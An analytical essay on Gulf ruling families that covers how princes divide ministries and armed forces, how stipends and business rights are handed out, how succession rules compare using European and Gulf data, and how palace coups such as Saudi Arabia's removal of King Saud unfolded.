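Saudi Arabia also divided its security forces. From the early 1960s, the defence ministry controlled the regular forces, the interior ministry controlled the police and internal security troops, and the National Guard was a separate army recruited largely from tribes loyal to the Al Saud.

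| Force | Prince in charge | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Army, navy and air force | Sultan | 2011 |
| National Guard | Abdullah, then his son Mutaib | 2017 |
| Police and internal security | Fahd, then Nayef | 2012 |

The division was less even than the table suggests. Fahd, Sultan and Nayef were full brothers, and another full brother, the present King Salman, was governor of Riyadh for nearly half a century. Abdullah was their half-brother. For many purposes there were two sides, and the National Guard gave Abdullah's side some protection against the full brothers.

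Dividing military command among princes makes some kinds of coup much harder. An army colonel who wants to abolish the monarchy, as officers did in Egypt and Iraq in the 1950s, must expect to fight troops commanded by a different prince. A prince who wants to seize power with his own force needs at least one other commander to join him or stay out of the fighting. Asking is a serious risk, because the other commander may report him to the king.

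Dividing military commands among relatives gives a king little protection once he has lost the support of most of them. They already have troops, officers and weapons, and he cannot disarm them without starting the fight he fears. The princes who removed King Saud in 1964 had Abdullah's National Guard on their side. They would have had a harder task if Saudi Arabia had had a single army with a commander the king had chosen.

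Dividing the armed forces among relatives therefore protects the family's rule better than it protects the ruler. It makes it difficult for one man to seize the state and easier for a broad group of relatives to replace the ruler. The worst case is an even split in the family, where each side has its own force and neither is sure it would lose, because a palace quarrel could then become a civil war.

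Hertog notes that during the contest between Saud and Faisal, the Royal Guard and the National Guard kept changing status and moving between ministries. In his view, these changes showed the balance of forces more vividly than anything else.

A relative who commands an armed force can still lose a contest for power. In 2006 Salem al-Ali, the senior member of the Salem branch, headed Kuwait's National Guard. He resisted the move to push his branch aside and, according to reports that Diwan cites, had earlier proposed a three-way arrangement that would have included him. He lost, and he did not use his troops. If bandwagoning works as Herb thinks, we should expect a commander not to fight when he can see that most of the family is on the other side.

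### Stipends, land and companies

Ruling families have never had enough ministries and military commands for every prince, so they also hand out money. Reliable figures are rare. In a 1996 cable that WikiLeaks later published, the US embassy in Riyadh reported monthly stipends of up to $270,000 for a son of Saudi Arabia's founder, about $27,000 for a grandson, $13,000 for a great-grandson and as little as $800 for the most distant relatives. The embassy put the total at about $2 billion a year, when the government's budget was about $40 billion.

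Payments on this scale shrink with each generation, but perhaps not fast enough to contain the total cost. Suppose a son of the founder has ten sons, and each of them has four. The ten grandsons together receive $270,000 a month, the same as their father. The forty great-grandsons together receive $520,000 a month, nearly twice as much, though each gets about a twentieth of what his grandfather got.

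A stipend gives a prince little power. It buys his goodwill while the king keeps paying, but it gives him no staff or soldiers to resist with if the payments stop. When a few relatives control the ministries and most live on stipends, the family is closer to a small ruling group with many pensioners than to a large ruling group.

Land and business rights are somewhere in between, since a prince can build a fortune that no longer depends on the ruler's monthly approval. For a long time, however, several rulers had promised much of the private economy to merchant families. Kamrava and colleagues describe a bargain in which these families gave up political influence in return for protected markets and government contracts. Foreign companies had to take a local partner and pay him regularly. In Kuwait and Oman, the rulers promised to keep their relatives out of business altogether. In Qatar,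 the ruler let his relatives do business because the merchants were fewer and weaker.

Those limits have since broken down almost everywhere. In Bahrain the change began in the 1970s, and the ruling family came to control much of the country's most valuable land. Qatar's royals moved into business on a large scale in the late 1980s, and Abu Dhabi's in the early 2000s. In Saudi Arabia the number of princes in business rose sharply in the 1990s, as those born in the 1960s and 1970s saw that they had little chance of high office. Diwan discusses the idea that business is a "safety valve" for princes whom the government cannot employ.

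Winning contracts may keep princes content, but it moves the problem to the merchants who would otherwise have won them. Those merchants lose part of what their families received for staying out of politics. They have mostly put up with this because they depend so heavily on state spending. Kamrava and colleagues expect more trouble from the wider public, because austerity will be hard to justify to them while royal fortunes grow.

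### Blocked reforms and surplus princes

Dividing the state among relatives makes it harder to run. In Saudi Arabia the defence ministry, the interior ministry and the National Guard each built hospitals for their own people, in addition to the health ministry's. These hospitals duplicate one another, but a prince has no reason to merge his with his half-brother's, because a hospital is one more thing he can offer his followers.

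Reforms that need several ministries to cooperate suffer most. *Princes, brokers, and bureaucrats* describes Saudi Arabia's Foreign Investment Act of 2000 as "lost between fiefdoms". A foreign company needed visas, land and labour permits as well as an investment licence, but the agency that issued the licence could not give orders to the ministries that controlled the rest.

A reform can also fail because its opponents have another prince to turn to. In 2008 and 2009 an economic board under Bahrain's crown prince tried to change the labour market. Business owners took their complaints to the prime minister, the king's uncle, and the government weakened the measures.

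Fiefdoms have had some advantages. Hertog points out that a determined minister could build a very good institution in his own domain without waiting for the rest of the state to improve. His example is the Saudi central bank, which American advisers designed with help from a finance minister who was also using his ministry to enrich himself and his business partners.

A family quarrel can do great damage when princes fight it through public institutions, as happened in Kuwait. Nasser al-Mohammed, the prime minister, and Ahmed al-Fahd, a deputy prime minister, were both nephews of the emir and possible future rulers. Diwan describes how each used parliament against the other. In June 2011 the prime minister's supporters in parliament abandoned Ahmed before a vote of no confidence, and he resigned. Two months later, leaked documents implicated the prime minister and his government in payments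 to as many as a third of the members of parliament. After months of street protests, he too left office.

Both princes were looking for allies outside the family because they could not win inside it, and neither was trying to weaken the monarchy. But voters and protesters then had demands of their own. Diwan counts seven elections between 2006 and early 2017, with no parliament completing its four-year term, and thinks rivalry within the family was one important cause.

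The most serious weakness is that princes can multiply faster than offices. If a dynasty's founder has 30 sons and each prince after him has three, there will be 90 grandsons, 270 great-grandsons and 810 princes in the next generation. A cabinet may grow only from 10 ministers to 30 over the same period. Hertog describes the 1970s oil boom, when Saudi Arabia created six ministries in 1975, as the last time the state expanded so quickly and its leaders could design new institutions so freely.

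The number of rivals affects a prince's calculation about whether to fight. A ruler with four serious rivals can offer each a sovereign ministry or an army, but a ruler with forty has to offer most of them something they will regard as an insult, or decide that most of them no longer count as rivals. Diwan observes that the supply of posts has not kept up with the number of ambitious royals, and that rulers increasingly appoint technocrats and loyalists, even to some of the sovereign ministries. The arrangement Herb described may depend on a family being large enough to fill the state's important posts but small enough for those posts to satisfy its ambitious members.

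### Oman and Bahrain as partial exceptions

Sultan Qaboos of Oman shared very little with his relatives. After he took power in 1970, his uncle Tariq became prime minister, but Tariq left within two years and Qaboos took over the post. He also kept the defence, foreign affairs and finance portfolios. Diwan calls his family's lack of influence over him uncharacteristic of the Gulf. Herb's case studies group Oman with the dynastic monarchies, but McDuffee reports that Herb also treated it as an intermediate case.

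Oman's dynasty survived for half a century without dividing the state among relatives, the practice Herb thinks makes dynasties secure. McDuffee considers this the best argument for Herb's critics, and suggests that oil money explains Oman's stability better. A possible reply is that Herb's rulers share power because their relatives are strong enough to demand it, and Qaboos, an only son with no brothers to placate, faced unusually little of this pressure. His rule still counts against any claim that a Gulf dynasty *must* divide the state to survive.

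Members of his family did eventually receive some compensation. By 2016 three of his cousins, all sons of Tariq, had substantial business interests. One of them, Haitham, was also minister of heritage and culture and is now sultan.

In Bahrain, members of the ruling family hold the important posts, but the eldest son normally inherits. Other relatives have little prospect of ruling, so a post cannot compensate them for losing the succession in quite the way Herb describes. Powerful relatives still insisted on having one.

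Diwan identifies three centres of power below King Hamad in the years around the 2011 uprising. The prime minister, Khalifa bin Salman, had been in office since before most Bahrainis were born. The crown prince oversaw the economy. A branch of the ruling family known as the Khawalid controlled the armed forces and the royal court, and its position grew stronger in 2008, when the crown prince gave up his post as commander-in-chief to one of its members.

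Bahrain's crown prince was certain to inherit the throne, but this gave him little power while he waited. In 2011 he was negotiating with the opposition when Saudi-led troops arrived, and the talks collapsed. His uncle's allies and the Khawalid were stronger afterwards.

When Bahrain's prime minister died in 2020, the king gave the post to his own son. The Khawalid were harder to remove from power. AGSIW's *Bahrain Cabinet Reshuffle* describes a later round of appointments in which a technocrat from the crown prince's camp replaced the oil minister, a son of the Khawalid commander of the armed forces. The commander remained in his post after the reshuffle.

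## Choosing the next ruler

A ruler can give ministries to several relatives, but only one of them can have the throne. The family has to settle who gets it every time a ruler dies, and the people around an ageing ruler start to worry about this long before he dies.

### The missing heir and the impatient heir

Suppose an eighty-year-old king has no declared heir. His generals and officials depend on his favour, which ends when he dies. Most of them would accept any of several princes so long as everyone else accepted the same one, because they could lose their posts or their lives in a fight. But none knows whom the others will support. This is the *coordination problem of succession*. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, a study of European monarchs, point out that it can endanger a king while he is alive. A prince who seizes the throne early gives everyone else a single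 candidate to support.

In *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, the same two political scientists also found that, across 28 states over 800 years, civil war became substantially more likely after a monarch died naturally. They focused on natural deaths because coups often happen in countries that are already troubled, while illness can kill a king in quiet times as well.

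A ruler can solve the coordination problem by naming an heir. The heir then has a reason to want the ruler gone, and his new rank brings him followers. John Herz, a political scientist, called this the *crown-prince problem* in 1952. Its severity depends partly on the heir's age. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that a son had time to wait for his father to die, while a brother or a general might not live long enough.

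A hypothetical example shows why an heir's age matters. Suppose the ruler is 60 and will die at 75, and his heir will live to 80. If the heir waits his turn, a brother of 58 will rule for 7 years and a son of 30 will rule for 35. A successful coup today would give either of them 15 more years on the throne, but if it failed, the son would lose five times as many years of rule as the brother.

| Heir | Years of rule if he waits | Years of rule if a coup succeeds now | Chance of success that makes a coup worthwhile |
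|---|---|---|---|
| Brother, aged 58 | 7 | 22 | above 32% |
| Son, aged 30 | 35 | 50 | above 70% |
| Son, aged 30, who sees an even chance that his father will replace him | 17.5 on average | 50 | above 35% |

By this reasoning, a son who doubts that his father will keep him as heir is nearly as dangerous as a brother. A ruler who can change his heir, as the kings of Bahrain and the emirs of Qatar can, may therefore lose some of the safety that a young heir should give him.

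Some sons overthrow their fathers instead of waiting to inherit. Qaboos of Oman was 29 and his father 59 when he did so, almost exactly the ages in the example. With British help, though, his chance of success was probably well above 70 per cent. Qatar's Hamad bin Khalifa had been the named heir for years when he overthrew his father in 1995.

### Election, seniority and primogeniture

Under *election within a family*, leading men choose the new ruler from the royal relatives after the old one dies. Anglo-Saxon England and the Holy Roman Empire worked roughly like this. The king has no crown prince to fear, but nobody can be sure who will succeed him. Some elective monarchies let the king name a successor, but this did not help much because kings delayed choosing or changed their minds. According to Kokkonen and Sundell, this kind of confusion led to the Norman invasion of England in 1066.

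*Agnatic seniority* passes the throne from brother to brother in order of age, and then to the next generation. Early Poland and Kievan Rus used it. Everyone knows who the heir is, but he is usually almost as old as the ruler. Saudi Arabia has followed a loose version since 1953. Six of the founder's sons have reigned in turn, though the family skipped brothers who seemed unsuitable or did not want the job.

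*Primogeniture* gives the throne to the ruler's eldest son. It deals with both succession problems, since everybody knows who the heir is and he is young enough to wait, but he may be incompetent or still a small child when he inherits.

That drawback mattered a great deal when kings led armies. Kokkonen and Sundell think it explains why so many European states kept election or seniority for so long, since both usually produced adult rulers. Smith (2025), in *Storm from the Steppes*, makes a similar argument about much of Asia. The horsemen of Inner Asia could easily leave a weak commander for a stronger one, so a dynasty that relied on them needed a proven adult in charge. Father-to-son succession tended to survive only where these armies did not reach. Yet rulers lasted much longer under it, reigning for just over 15 years on average across more than 300 dynasties in Europe and Asia, compared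 with about 6 under other systems.

A Gulf sheikh before oil probably had more in common with the horsemen's chiefs than with a late medieval king. He had to keep the loyalty of tribal allies who could move away, which a boy could not have done.

### What happened to 961 monarchs

Kokkonen and Sundell recorded how 961 monarchs in 42 European states left the throne between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if opponents at home murdered him, forced him to abdicate or killed him in a civil war. They left out removals by foreign enemies.

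| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Mean reign in years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Mean age at accession | 26.0 | 30.4 | 35.3 |
| Mean age gap between ruler and successor | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |
| Followed by a son | 56% | 25% | 22% |

The differences are large, and the age gaps are in the order Tullock's argument implies. The result also holds under a narrower definition of a deposition. John Morby's reference work *Dynasties of the World* leaves out nearly all murders and deaths in civil war. With its list, the shares fall to 8, 21 and 43 per cent, but the order is the same.

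Simple percentages can mislead, because a king who reigns for forty years could be deposed at any point in that time, while one who dies after two has had much less exposure to the risk. Primogeniture also spread over the centuries, and later kings might have been safer for other reasons. The estimates here therefore come from survival models, which compare the risk of deposition among monarchs who have lasted equally long, and they allow for a general trend over time. Compared with election, primogeniture was associated with a 75 per cent lower risk and agnatic seniority with a 98 per cent higher one.

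Also controlling for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state reduced the advantage of primogeniture to about 63 per cent. The extra danger of seniority compared with election could then be due to chance under the broad definition, though not under Morby's. The evidence for the benefits of primogeniture is therefore much clearer than the evidence about which of the other two rules is worse.

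Countries that chose primogeniture may just have been calmer places, so Kokkonen and Sundell ran a second set of models that compare each state only with itself. These estimates depend on the 12 of the 42 states that changed their succession rule during the period. With the full set of controls, the risk was 66 per cent lower under primogeniture than under election on the broad definition, and 79 per cent lower on Morby's. Under seniority it was 2.6 times as high as under election on one definition and 10.7 times as high on the other. A gap that wide suggests that the seniority estimate is based on few cases.

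This test controls for whatever stays constant about a country, but not for what changes at the same time as the rule. A king who has just beaten his nobles may be able to impose primogeniture, and he may be hard to depose for the same reason. The way the authors dated the rules could also make primogeniture look slightly better than it is. A new succession law counts only if at least one succession followed it and the new monarch then survived his first year. If a king proclaimed his son's right to inherit and rebels threw the son out within months, the law does not count as primogeniture. However, the same requirement applies to every rule, and the main findings held when the authors classified states by what they did in practice.

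The evidence for why primogeniture works is weaker than the evidence that it does. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were four to six times as likely to have lost the throne as those succeeded by sons. This is weaker support for Tullock than it appears, because a deposed king seldom picks his successor. If rebels remove him and crown his brother, he is counted as a king succeeded by a brother, even if his son had been the heir all along. Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledge the problem and call this the best test available to them.

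Their results on parliaments are also relevant to councils. Monarchs in states with a parliament faced about half the risk of deposition in models that compare different countries, but the benefit disappears in models that compare each state with itself over time. Parliaments may have been more common where kings were already safe. The measure is crude, though, because it records only whether a parliament met at least once in a century.

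### Nine monarchies in modern times

Kokkonen and Sundell also looked at nine of the remaining absolute monarchies, where 44 rulers came to the throne between 1900 and 2010. Relatives or other members of the elite removed none of the 11 rulers in Bahrain, Brunei and Morocco, which used primogeniture. They removed 11 of the 33 rulers in Abu Dhabi, Jordan, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, including at least one in each state.

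If the eleven depositions had fallen at random among the 44 rulers, the chance that none would be in the primogeniture group would be about 2.5 per cent. But rulers of the same state are not independent cases, and three countries are weak evidence for a rule about monarchy. Four of the eleven depositions happened in Abu Dhabi, three of them in the 1920s, when it was a poor pearling town.

The classification also involves some judgement. Moroccan law and Jordan's law of 1952 both prefer the eldest son, but the king can choose a younger son in Morocco or a brother in Jordan. Morocco counts as primogeniture because no king had used the exception, and Jordan counts as appointment because a king had. Moving Jordan to primogeniture would make the count one deposition among 15 rulers under primogeniture and ten among 29 elsewhere, which is still a big difference. Oman's coup of 1970 and Qatar's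 of 1995 count against election, although in both the ruler lost his throne to the kind of heir who is expected to wait his turn.

No palace coup has removed a Gulf ruler since the count ended, whatever the succession rule.

### Whether relatives protect a ruler

Large families seem to have made European kings safer, even though relatives were also possible rivals. Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) studied 27 monarchies in *Blood Is Thicker than Water* and found that having more relatives lowered a monarch's risk of deposition. Female relatives lowered the risk from both inside and outside the family, while male relatives mainly protected the monarch against outsiders. Male relatives also made civil war less likely.

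One possible reason is that a sister or daughter could marry into a powerful house and bring the king an ally without claiming the throne herself. A brother could raise troops against rebellious nobles but later use them against the king. The finding about men fits the Gulf quite well, since princes commanding troops there have protected the family's rule better than they have protected the ruler himself.

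Primogeniture fails when a ruler has no son. Wang (2018) found that Chinese emperors stayed in power longer than European monarchs, which he attributes to their marriage customs. An emperor could take many concubines, so he nearly always had a male heir, and this reduced palace coups. In Europe, the Church limited a king to one wife at a time and made it hard to replace her, so more kings had no son and were at greater risk of being deposed.

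Chinese emperors had about seven sons on average, and more than 80 per cent had at least one, according to Wang's essay *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit*. The essay makes a more modest claim about how long rulers lasted than his 2018 paper did. It finds that Chinese rulers lasted about as long as European ones, and that both did better than rulers in the Islamic world, whose probability of deposition reached almost 60 per cent in the eighteenth century.

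Only about 45 per cent of the emperors who passed the throne down within the family left it to their first-born son. Many must have chosen among their sons, as emirs of Qatar can, and this does not seem to have made them less secure than European kings. That does not fit well with the invented numbers above, in which a father's freedom to choose made a son more dangerous. Having a son ready to succeed may matter more than having a fixed rule about which son it should be.

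Marriage customs are only one proposed explanation. *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism* also finds that Chinese emperors became much safer between the seventh and tenth centuries, but attributes this mainly to a decline in conflict within the elite. A table of reigns may not show whether a king was secure because he had many sons or because the elite was calm.

### Bad for rulers and good for families?

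Herb thinks family consensus, with offices for those who lost the contest for the throne, helped hold the Gulf dynasties together. In the European data, passing the throne among brothers is about the worst arrangement for a ruler. The two claims cannot both be right if they are about the same thing.

Herb's argument is largely compatible with Kokkonen and Sundell's findings, because Herb is writing about families and they are counting individual monarchs. Abu Dhabi, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia account for 29 of the 44 modern rulers in the data. Members of the elite, mostly close relatives, removed ten of the 29, and all five families remained in power. Deposing a ruler who is too sick or too extravagant to govern may even help the family.

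But European dynasties also did better under primogeniture. In *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, Kokkonen and Sundell summarise a later book they wrote with Jørgen Møller. In a sample of 27 monarchies, primogeniture was associated with longer dynasties as well as longer reigns, and with fewer civil wars when the throne changed hands.

States that used primogeniture also lasted longer. Of the 19 in the 2014 study that used it throughout, ten were still independent in 1800. Eight of the other nine joined another state peacefully, mostly because one person inherited both thrones, and a foreign army conquered the ninth. All eleven states that kept to election or seniority lost their independence, nine of them by conquest. A ruling family loses power when its kingdom disappears, so in Europe election and seniority seem to have been bad for kings' relatives as well as for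 kings.

Distinguishing a family's survival from a ruler's therefore resolves only part of the disagreement. We still need to explain why Gulf families survived under a succession rule that destroyed others.

Foreign protection is one possible reason Gulf families could depose a ruler without losing the country soon afterwards. Britain, and later the United States, kept most hostile neighbours out of the Gulf. Medieval Europe had few such protectors, and when a Polish or Byzantine court quarrelled, its neighbours were ready to take advantage.

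The offices that Gulf rulers gave to their relatives may be another. The 58-year-old brother will rule for only 7 years if he waits. Suppose he also holds a ministry and an army that together are worth half as much to him as the throne. Holding them for the 15 years he waits is worth another 7.5 years of rule, so waiting is worth 14.5 years in total. A coup is then worthwhile only if it has a 66 per cent chance of success, up from 32 per cent without the posts. That makes him almost as patient as a son without a post.

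Some Saudi crown princes showed this sort of patience. Abdullah became heir in 1982, when he was in his late fifties and already commanded the National Guard. He waited 23 years, the last ten under a king disabled by a stroke. Sultan held the defence ministry and died while still crown prince. But an heir with an army is also more likely to succeed in a coup, so the post keeps the peace only if it increases the appeal of waiting more than the appeal of a coup.

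If this is right, consensus works in the Gulf because relatives who are passed over for the throne have offices they could lose, and choosing rulers the same way would be dangerous without those offices. This fits what happened in Abu Dhabi in the 1920s, when the throne passed between brothers, the family had very little to give those who were passed over, and the brothers killed each other.

Some of these families may also have had no easy way to adopt primogeniture. Kokkonen and Sundell argue that the rule spread in Europe partly because monogamy left kings with few sons, so there were fewer people to exclude. The founder of Saudi Arabia had dozens of sons. When he died in 1953, strict primogeniture would have excluded all but one of them, along with their descendants, from ever ruling.

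### How the Gulf families decide

Grabowski and colleagues conclude that the choice of an heir in the Gulf is still weakly institutionalised and is made by a narrow circle of the ruling family. The written rules require a candidate to be a man from the right line of descent. Only Kuwait sets a minimum age, 18, and no state requires experience. The families of Abu Dhabi and Dubai do not disclose how they choose their rulers.

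Handovers have been mostly orderly despite weak rules. Grabowski and colleagues list ten changes of ruler in the six states between 2004 and 2023, and in eight of them the man already known as the heir took over. The exceptions are Kuwait's second change of 2006 and Oman's in 2020. Rulers have replaced heirs more often than relatives have disputed a vacant throne, so the contest now usually comes earlier, over who becomes crown prince. One would hope to see a family council involved in that choice.

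Khalaf (2005), in *Problems of Succession in the GCC States*, did not expect much from such councils. He wrote that each ruling family had one in some form, but that real power lay with a small core around the ruler. This core consisted of brothers in Saudi Arabia and cousins in Kuwait and Qatar. In 2006, Saudi Arabia created a council that looked stronger.

#### Saudi Arabia's Allegiance Council

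King Abdullah set up the council by decree in October 2006. Each surviving son of the founder has a seat, and so does one son of each brother who has died or cannot serve. The king proposes up to three candidates for crown prince. The council can reject them all and nominate its own candidate. If the king refuses that candidate, the members choose the crown prince by voting between the king's candidate and theirs, so on paper they can overrule the king. The decree also provides for a medical committee to report on a king who may be too ill to rule, a sensible precaution after Fahd's illness in the last ten years of his reign.

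The decree exempted Sultan, the crown prince at the time, so the council had no heir to choose until he died in 2011. Abdullah then picked Nayef, and picked Salman when Nayef died the next year. Neither choice is known to have involved a contested vote. Prince Talal, who had lost the quarrel over aviation six decades earlier, resigned from the council within weeks of Nayef's appointment.

In 2013 Abdullah made Muqrin, the founder's youngest surviving son, second deputy prime minister, a post that usually marked out the next in line after the crown prince. The council approved the choice in March 2014, when Muqrin received the new title of deputy crown prince.

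| Date | What the king wanted | Result as the royal court announced it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | Muqrin as deputy crown prince | More than three-quarters in favour |
| April 2015 | Mohammed bin Nayef as crown prince in place of Muqrin | A majority in favour |
| June 2017 | Mohammed bin Salman as crown prince in place of Mohammed bin Nayef | 31 of 34 in favour |

Abdullah's 2014 announcement also said that nobody could change the decision. He died ten months later, and Salman changed the decision within a hundred days of taking the throne. Grabowski and colleagues cite the declaration as an example of how little such assurances can mean.

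A council that never refuses a king might still restrain him, because he won't propose a candidate he knows the princes would reject. This could explain the large majority for Muqrin, since he was a son of the founder and few princes had reason to fear him. In the later votes, though, the members were more likely following the king. In little more than three years, the council approved one heir, then his replacement, and then the replacement's replacement, who was the king's own son and 31 years old.

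A prince who expected the others to say yes had strong reason to say yes too, because his vote alone would not have blocked the candidate and opposing the winner would have done him considerable harm. The need to coordinate favours the king, because he can announce his candidate to everyone at once, while the princes who object have to find each other first.

As things stand, the council's members will be asked to pledge allegiance to a man who already runs the government. The council might matter more if a king died without an agreed crown prince, a situation it has not yet faced.

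#### Qatar's family council

Qatar's emir created a Ruling Family Council by decree in 2000. Its one important task under the constitution is to declare the throne vacant if the emir dies or can no longer perform his duties. The emir appoints its members from his own family, so they would need unusual courage to declare him unfit against his will.

The emir, not the council, chooses the heir, though he must first consult relatives and other notables. In 2003 Hamad bin Khalifa replaced his son Jassim as heir with a younger son, Tamim, and he handed Tamim the throne ten years later. Tamim, now in his forties, had still not named an heir in 2025. He therefore has no crown prince who might threaten him, but his relatives would have to agree on a successor quickly if he died suddenly.

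#### Oman's sealed letter

Qaboos had no children and never named an heir in public. Oman's basic law of 1996 gave the family council three days after his death to choose a new sultan. If it could not agree, the defence council would open a letter in which Qaboos had named his choice.

The letter was an ingenious answer to both succession problems. Nobody could gather followers as crown prince, because nobody knew who the heir was, possibly not even the heir himself. But everyone knew the letter named someone, so the family had a name to accept if it could not agree on another. The letter was less useful to officials who wanted to know in advance whether they would keep their jobs.

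Qaboos died on 10 January 2020. The family announced that it would follow his wishes and had his letter opened, without using the three days it had to choose a successor itself. His cousin Haitham bin Tariq became sultan on 11 January. The council may have had no strong disagreement to settle, or its members may have feared starting one. Either way, Qaboos had chosen the new sultan, though he could no longer punish anyone who ignored his choice. The choice held because each prince could expect the others to accept it.

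Haitham ended the arrangement in January 2021, when he issued a new basic law under which the throne passes to the sultan's eldest son. His son Theyazin became Oman's first crown prince. The change settles who comes next and takes the choice away from the family council. It also gives Haitham the sort of heir Qaboos had avoided having, though Theyazin was only 30 at the time and his father was 65.

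#### Kuwait in 2006

Kuwait's emir, Jaber al-Ahmad, died on 15 January 2006. Saad al-Abdullah had been crown prince for almost 28 years and became emir automatically. By then he was so ill that people doubted he could recite the short oath the constitution required him to take before parliament.

Saad belonged to the Salem branch of the family. Most of the family wanted the prime minister, Sabah al-Ahmad of the Jaber branch, who had been running the country for some time. Some of Saad's relatives insisted that he take the oath. The family had no council or senior figure whom both sides would obey, and the quarrel went on in public for about a week, which was very unusual for a Gulf ruling family.

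A succession law of 1964 allows the cabinet to refer an emir to parliament if it finds that he has lost the ability to rule, and parliament can then remove him by a two-thirds vote. The cabinet referred Saad, and on 24 January the members voted unanimously to remove him. He had agreed to abdicate, but his letter arrived too late to stop the vote. Parliament approved Sabah as emir five days later.

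No other Gulf succession of the period gave a body outside the family such a large role in the outcome. Parliament's vote solved a coordination problem that the family could not solve alone, because every prince, officer and official learned at the same moment who had won. The vote also allowed the Salem branch to yield to a legal procedure, which may have been easier than yielding to cousins.

However, this is only limited evidence of parliament's independence. Sabah led the cabinet that sent it the case, and most of the family already supported him. If the two branches had been evenly matched, members of parliament would have been taking sides in a dangerous quarrel, and it is hard to know whether the losing branch would have accepted the result.

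Kuwait's parliament still had a formal role in 2020, when it approved Mishal al-Ahmad as crown prince. Mishal became emir in December 2023 and dissolved parliament the following May. Three weeks later he named Sabah Khaled as his heir, with no parliament sitting to give the approval the constitution requires.

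## Palace coups inside the ruling families

Gulf ruling families have sometimes turned against the rulers they chose. Since 1950, relatives have removed or killed eight Gulf rulers and kept a ninth off his throne for six days, but no family lost power as a result.

The table covers the twelve thrones of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain, Oman and the seven emirates that now form the UAE, from 1950 through 2024. It includes a ruler if a relative killed him or took his throne by force or the threat of force.

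| Ruler and date | Challenger | Armed force that mattered | Foreign role | What became of the ruler | Next ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saud, Saudi Arabia, 1964 | Half-brother Faisal | National Guard, under another half-brother | None decisive | Exile; died in Athens in 1969 | Faisal |
| Saqr, Sharjah, 1965 | Cousin Khalid | British-officered local troops | Britain organised it | Exile; came back armed in 1972 | Khalid |
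| Shakhbut, Abu Dhabi, 1966 | Brother Zayed | British-officered local troops | Britain organised it with the family | Exile, then return home | Zayed |
| Said, Oman, 1970 | Son Qaboos | Sultan's own army, under British officers | Britain organised it | Exile; died in London in 1972 | Qaboos |
| Khalid, Sharjah, January 1972 | Cousin Saqr, the former ruler | Saqr's small band, then federal troops against it | None decisive | Died in the attack | Khalid's brother Sultan |
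| Ahmad, Qatar, February 1972 | Cousin Khalifa | Qatar's forces, behind Khalifa | Saudi backing, by most accounts | Exile; died in 1977 | Khalifa |
| Faisal, Saudi Arabia, 1975 | A nephew | None | None known | Died of gunshot wounds | Half-brother Khalid |
| Sultan, Sharjah, 1987 | Brother Abdulaziz | Sharjah's guard, under Abdulaziz | Other UAE rulers stepped in | Back on the throne after six days | Sultan himself |
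| Khalifa, Qatar, 1995 | Son Hamad | Qatar's forces, under Hamad | Quick foreign recognition | Exile; returned in 2004 | Hamad |

The list excludes disputes over who should be heir, even serious ones. In Ras al-Khaimah in 2003, for example, the ruler replaced a son who had been his heir since 1958, and tanks took up positions in front of several palaces, according to *Succession Challenges in the Arab Gulf Monarchies* (Kéchichian, 2015). The list also excludes the Kuwaiti emir whom parliament lawfully removed in 2006, and Ali bin Abdullah of Qatar, who abdicated in favour of his son in 1960. Khalaf describes every change of ruler in Qatar from 1949 to 1995 as a forced abdication, but it is not clear that anyone threatened Ali with violence.

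### How often relatives removed a ruler

| Throne | Reigns that ended, 1950–2024 | Ended by relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 6 | 2 |
| Kuwait | 7 | 0 |
| Qatar | 4 | 2 |
| Bahrain | 2 | 0 |
| Oman | 2 | 1 |
| Abu Dhabi | 3 | 1 |
| Sharjah | 3 | 2 |
| The other five emirates | 8 | 0 |
| All twelve thrones | 35 | 8 |

Relatives ended 23 per cent of these reigns. The share rises to 29 per cent if the definition includes Qatar in 1960 and Kuwait in 2006, and falls to 17 per cent if it excludes the two murders, in which neither killer became ruler. The count leaves out the 1987 coup in Sharjah because Sultan returned to power.

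Seven of the eight removals happened between 1964 and 1975, however, so an average over 75 years is misleading. Relatives ended 7 of the 15 reigns that finished between 1950 and 1975, but only 1 of the 20 that have finished since. The change is even clearer when measured in years of rule, which also include the reigns of current rulers. Relatives removed or killed a ruler about once in every 45 years of rule before 1976, compared with once in 588 years of rule from 1976 to 2024.

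Britain, which had organised three of the seven early removals, ended its protection of the Gulf sheikhdoms in 1971. Oil prices then rose steeply in 1973 and 1974, so rulers had much more to give their relatives. The two changes came so close together, and the cases are so few, that we cannot tell from the timing alone which mattered more.

### Saudi Arabia, 1958 to 1964

Saud became king in 1953, with his half-brother Faisal as crown prince. His spending left the kingdom with large debts, and he gave his young sons important posts that his brothers had expected for themselves. In March 1958 Syria's intelligence chief publicly accused him of paying for a plot to kill Gamal Abdel Nasser, the Egyptian leader. Senior princes used the embarrassment to make Saud hand the running of the government to Faisal that same month, though Saud remained king.

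This division of power lasted less than three years. Faisal cut spending, which left the king with less to give his followers. In December 1960 Saud took the government back with the help of Prince Talal, who became finance minister, but the two men soon fell out. By the autumn of 1962 Saud was in poor health, and a revolution in neighbouring Yemen had brought Egyptian troops close to the Saudi border. Faisal returned as prime minister, with senior princes in the sovereign ministries.

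The princes had now taken the government away from Saud twice, but they could not be sure of keeping it while he remained king. At the end of 1963 he asked for his powers back. The Royal Guard took up positions around his palace, while the National Guard supported Faisal. On 29 March 1964 leading clerics ruled that Saud should remain king but that Faisal should exercise all royal powers. Dozens of princes endorsed the ruling, and the Royal Guard soon came under Faisal's control.

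Saud tried again that autumn. Princes and clerics met in Riyadh at the end of October, and on 2 November the clerics declared Faisal king in Saud's place. Saud held out for some weeks before accepting this, and left the country in January 1965.

The clerics had no troops, and they acted only after most of the senior princes had agreed. But their ruling released soldiers, officials and tribal leaders from their oath to Saud on the same day. This solved much the same coordination problem as the Kuwaiti parliament's vote in 2006. The ruling would probably have failed against a king whom most of his brothers still supported.

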